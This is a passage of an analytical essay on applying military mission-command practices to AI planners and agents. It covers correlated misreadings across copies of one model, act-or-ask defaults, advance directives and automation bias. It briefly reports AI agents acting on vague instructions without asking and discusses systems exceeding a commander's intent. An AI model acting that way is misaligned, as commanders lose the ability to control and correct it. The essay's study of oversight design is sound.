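When a captain misreads an order, the mistake normally affects one company. Suppose ten battalions each have an AI planner, and each planner has a 10 percent chance of misreading the dawn deadline. On average, one battalion will get it wrong. If the planners err independently, the chance that five or more get it wrong is about one in 600. If all ten are copies of one model and always misread alike, the chance that all ten get it wrong is one in ten.

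Using copies of a single model also makes the mistake harder to notice. If one battalion plans to have its first tanks across by dawn and the other nine plan to have everyone across, a combined rehearsal will probably expose the conflict. But if all ten have the same wrong deadline, the rehearsal will go smoothly and reassure everyone. Three officers in Murphy's Australian experiment agreed with one another but not with their superior, and this could happen routinely among copies of one model.

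A misreading can also pass down a chain without anyone catching it. In Abbaschian's story of the head of state, after the AI assistant chooses the more drastic reading, the defence ministry's own AI system takes the letter as an order rather than a query. The minister reads a summary and takes the absence of hedging as a sign of urgency, and by then the mistake looks official. Abbaschian cites research finding that people in ordinary conversation stop to clear something up about once every 1.4 minutes, and do so less often when they know they are talking to a machine.

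Officers also misread orders in the same ways, because they attend the same schools and learn the same vocabulary. Reading alike has an advantage too, since planners that all interpret the order correctly will produce plans that fit together. And as Nichols points out, engineers who find a flaw in one copy can look for it and fix it in the others.

Real copies wouldn't match perfectly, since their answers vary from run to run and each would work from a different battalion's order. The true chance in the example is therefore probably somewhere between one in 600 and one in ten, and Nichols offers no measurements that would narrow that range. Having one or two battalions use a different model would be an easy precaution, in addition to having an officer read the order independently.

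### What armies have tested

Armies have used mission command in some form for more than 150 years, in wars they badly wanted to win. This suggests that the practices do no serious harm, because an army would probably have dropped one that did. It is much weaker evidence that they help, since the armies that delegated well also chose and trained their officers well.

Few experiments have tested these practices, and the most direct one, Shattuck's, had no comparison group. The evidence from AI systems mostly concerns related skills, such as asking for a missing fact or noticing that the user's request doesn't support an action. It doesn't show whether a planner that briefs its commander produces better plans than one that doesn't.

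Designers of AI planners could test the backbrief more easily than armies can. Suppose it raised the share of plans that match the commander's intent from 34 percent, Shattuck's strictest figure, to 50 percent. An experiment would need about 150 cases with the backbrief and 150 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If each captain handled two cases, that would take 150 captains, and Shattuck had 16. AI planners could write the plans in an afternoon, and the hard part would be finding enough commanders to hear the briefs and judge the plans.

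Some of the practices also need less proof than others. A confirmation brief takes a few minutes and does little harm if it doesn't help, so weak evidence is enough to justify trying it. Letting a machine depart from its orders could get people killed, and 150 years of use by human officers isn't enough evidence to justify that.

### Act or ask

By default, the Army expects a subordinate in doubt to act within the commander's intent. Most AI proposals, including OpenAI's 2025 Spec, ProvenanceGuard and Microsoft's draft code, have the machine ask or stop instead. Anthropic's guidance is in between, since it lets Claude go ahead with choices that are easy to reverse.

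Writers on military machines disagree about whether these practices carry over. Nichols wants agents to carry on when cut off, and Hepworth and colleagues describe a fictional vehicle that takes a detour when its message fails. Annett and Giordano regard unanticipated behaviour as a critical problem for command, and call it "insubordination by algorithm" when a system exceeds its commander's intent. The Army would also object to exceeding the intent, but it wants captains to do things nobody anticipated, provided they stay within that intent.

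The defaults differ partly because people and machines seem to err in opposite directions. Generals have long complained about officers who wait for permission, and a rule that favours acting helps correct that habit. In the 2025 software tests, AI agents mostly acted on vague reports without asking, and the same rule would make that worse. Newer models may behave differently, and Claude Code does ask more often on harder tasks. Designers should measure which way a system errs before they choose its default.

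Circumstances also matter. The captain at the river has a dead radio and about five hours until dawn, and could lose the ford by waiting. A planner at headquarters may be able to ask its commander in the next room.

Hepworth and colleagues describe a way to avoid some of these choices, which they credit to Devitt. Commanders could give machines advance directives, like those patients use to state which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. Someone directing uncrewed vehicles on the hill might say, "If the bridge goes and you can't reach me, send two vehicles to hold the ford and keep the rest where they are." This replaces the machine's guess with the commander's judgement, but the machine still needs a default for situations the commander has not foreseen.

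### Agents and advisers

A machine needs much more in place to follow the Army's default safely than a planner needs to give advice.

| Premise | Agent that acts when in doubt | Planner that only advises |
|---|---|---|
| Settled aim | The commander has settled the part of the aim that the decision depends on | The commander can leave the aim open and compare options for different end states |
| Shared background | The agent can reliably fill in what the order leaves out about this kind of decision | The planner lists its assumptions and the staff corrects them |
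| Explaining shows understanding | The agent has passed many surprise tests, including easy ones | The planner has passed some tests, and a person checks each plan |
| Wants success, answers for failure | Tests have turned up no competing aim, and a named person has accepted the risk | The commander decides and answers for it, as with a human staff |
| Misreadings stay local | Limits stop many copies from acting on the same reading at once | Someone reads the order without the planner's help |
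| Practices are tested | Trials cover this machine and this kind of decision | There is enough evidence to justify a few minutes of briefing |

The agent doesn't need to fear punishment or trust its commander, because tests and limits can largely replace the fear and trust that guide a captain. The condition on background is probably the hardest to meet, because the Army's default works only for a subordinate who can tell whether an action fits the intent. If a machine can't do that reliably, telling it to act within the intent barely limits what it does.

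An AI planner that only advises needs these practices less than one that acts on its own, because a person can catch its mistakes before they affect the battle. If an adviser wrongly assumes that a ford is too deep to cross, a sergeant can correct it and the unit loses a few minutes. If an agent controlling the vehicles makes the same mistake without radio contact, the division may still be on the wrong side of the river at dawn.

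However, this protection works only if people use it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* warns of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's recommendations without checking them, and expects junior leaders under time pressure to be especially prone to it. A commander who approves every plan within thirty seconds is in effect using the adviser as an agent, without the tests an agent should have passed. A headquarters that stops checking its planner drifts into being directed by it. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study in which US military cadets were less willing to deploy with machines that directed them than with machines they directed.

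A headquarters can test for this too during exercises. The staff could occasionally add a seriously flawed plan to the planner's recommendations, such as one that relies on a bridge the enemy has destroyed, and count how often the commander notices the flaw. If the commander usually approves these plans, the headquarters should hold the planner to the standards in the agent's column.
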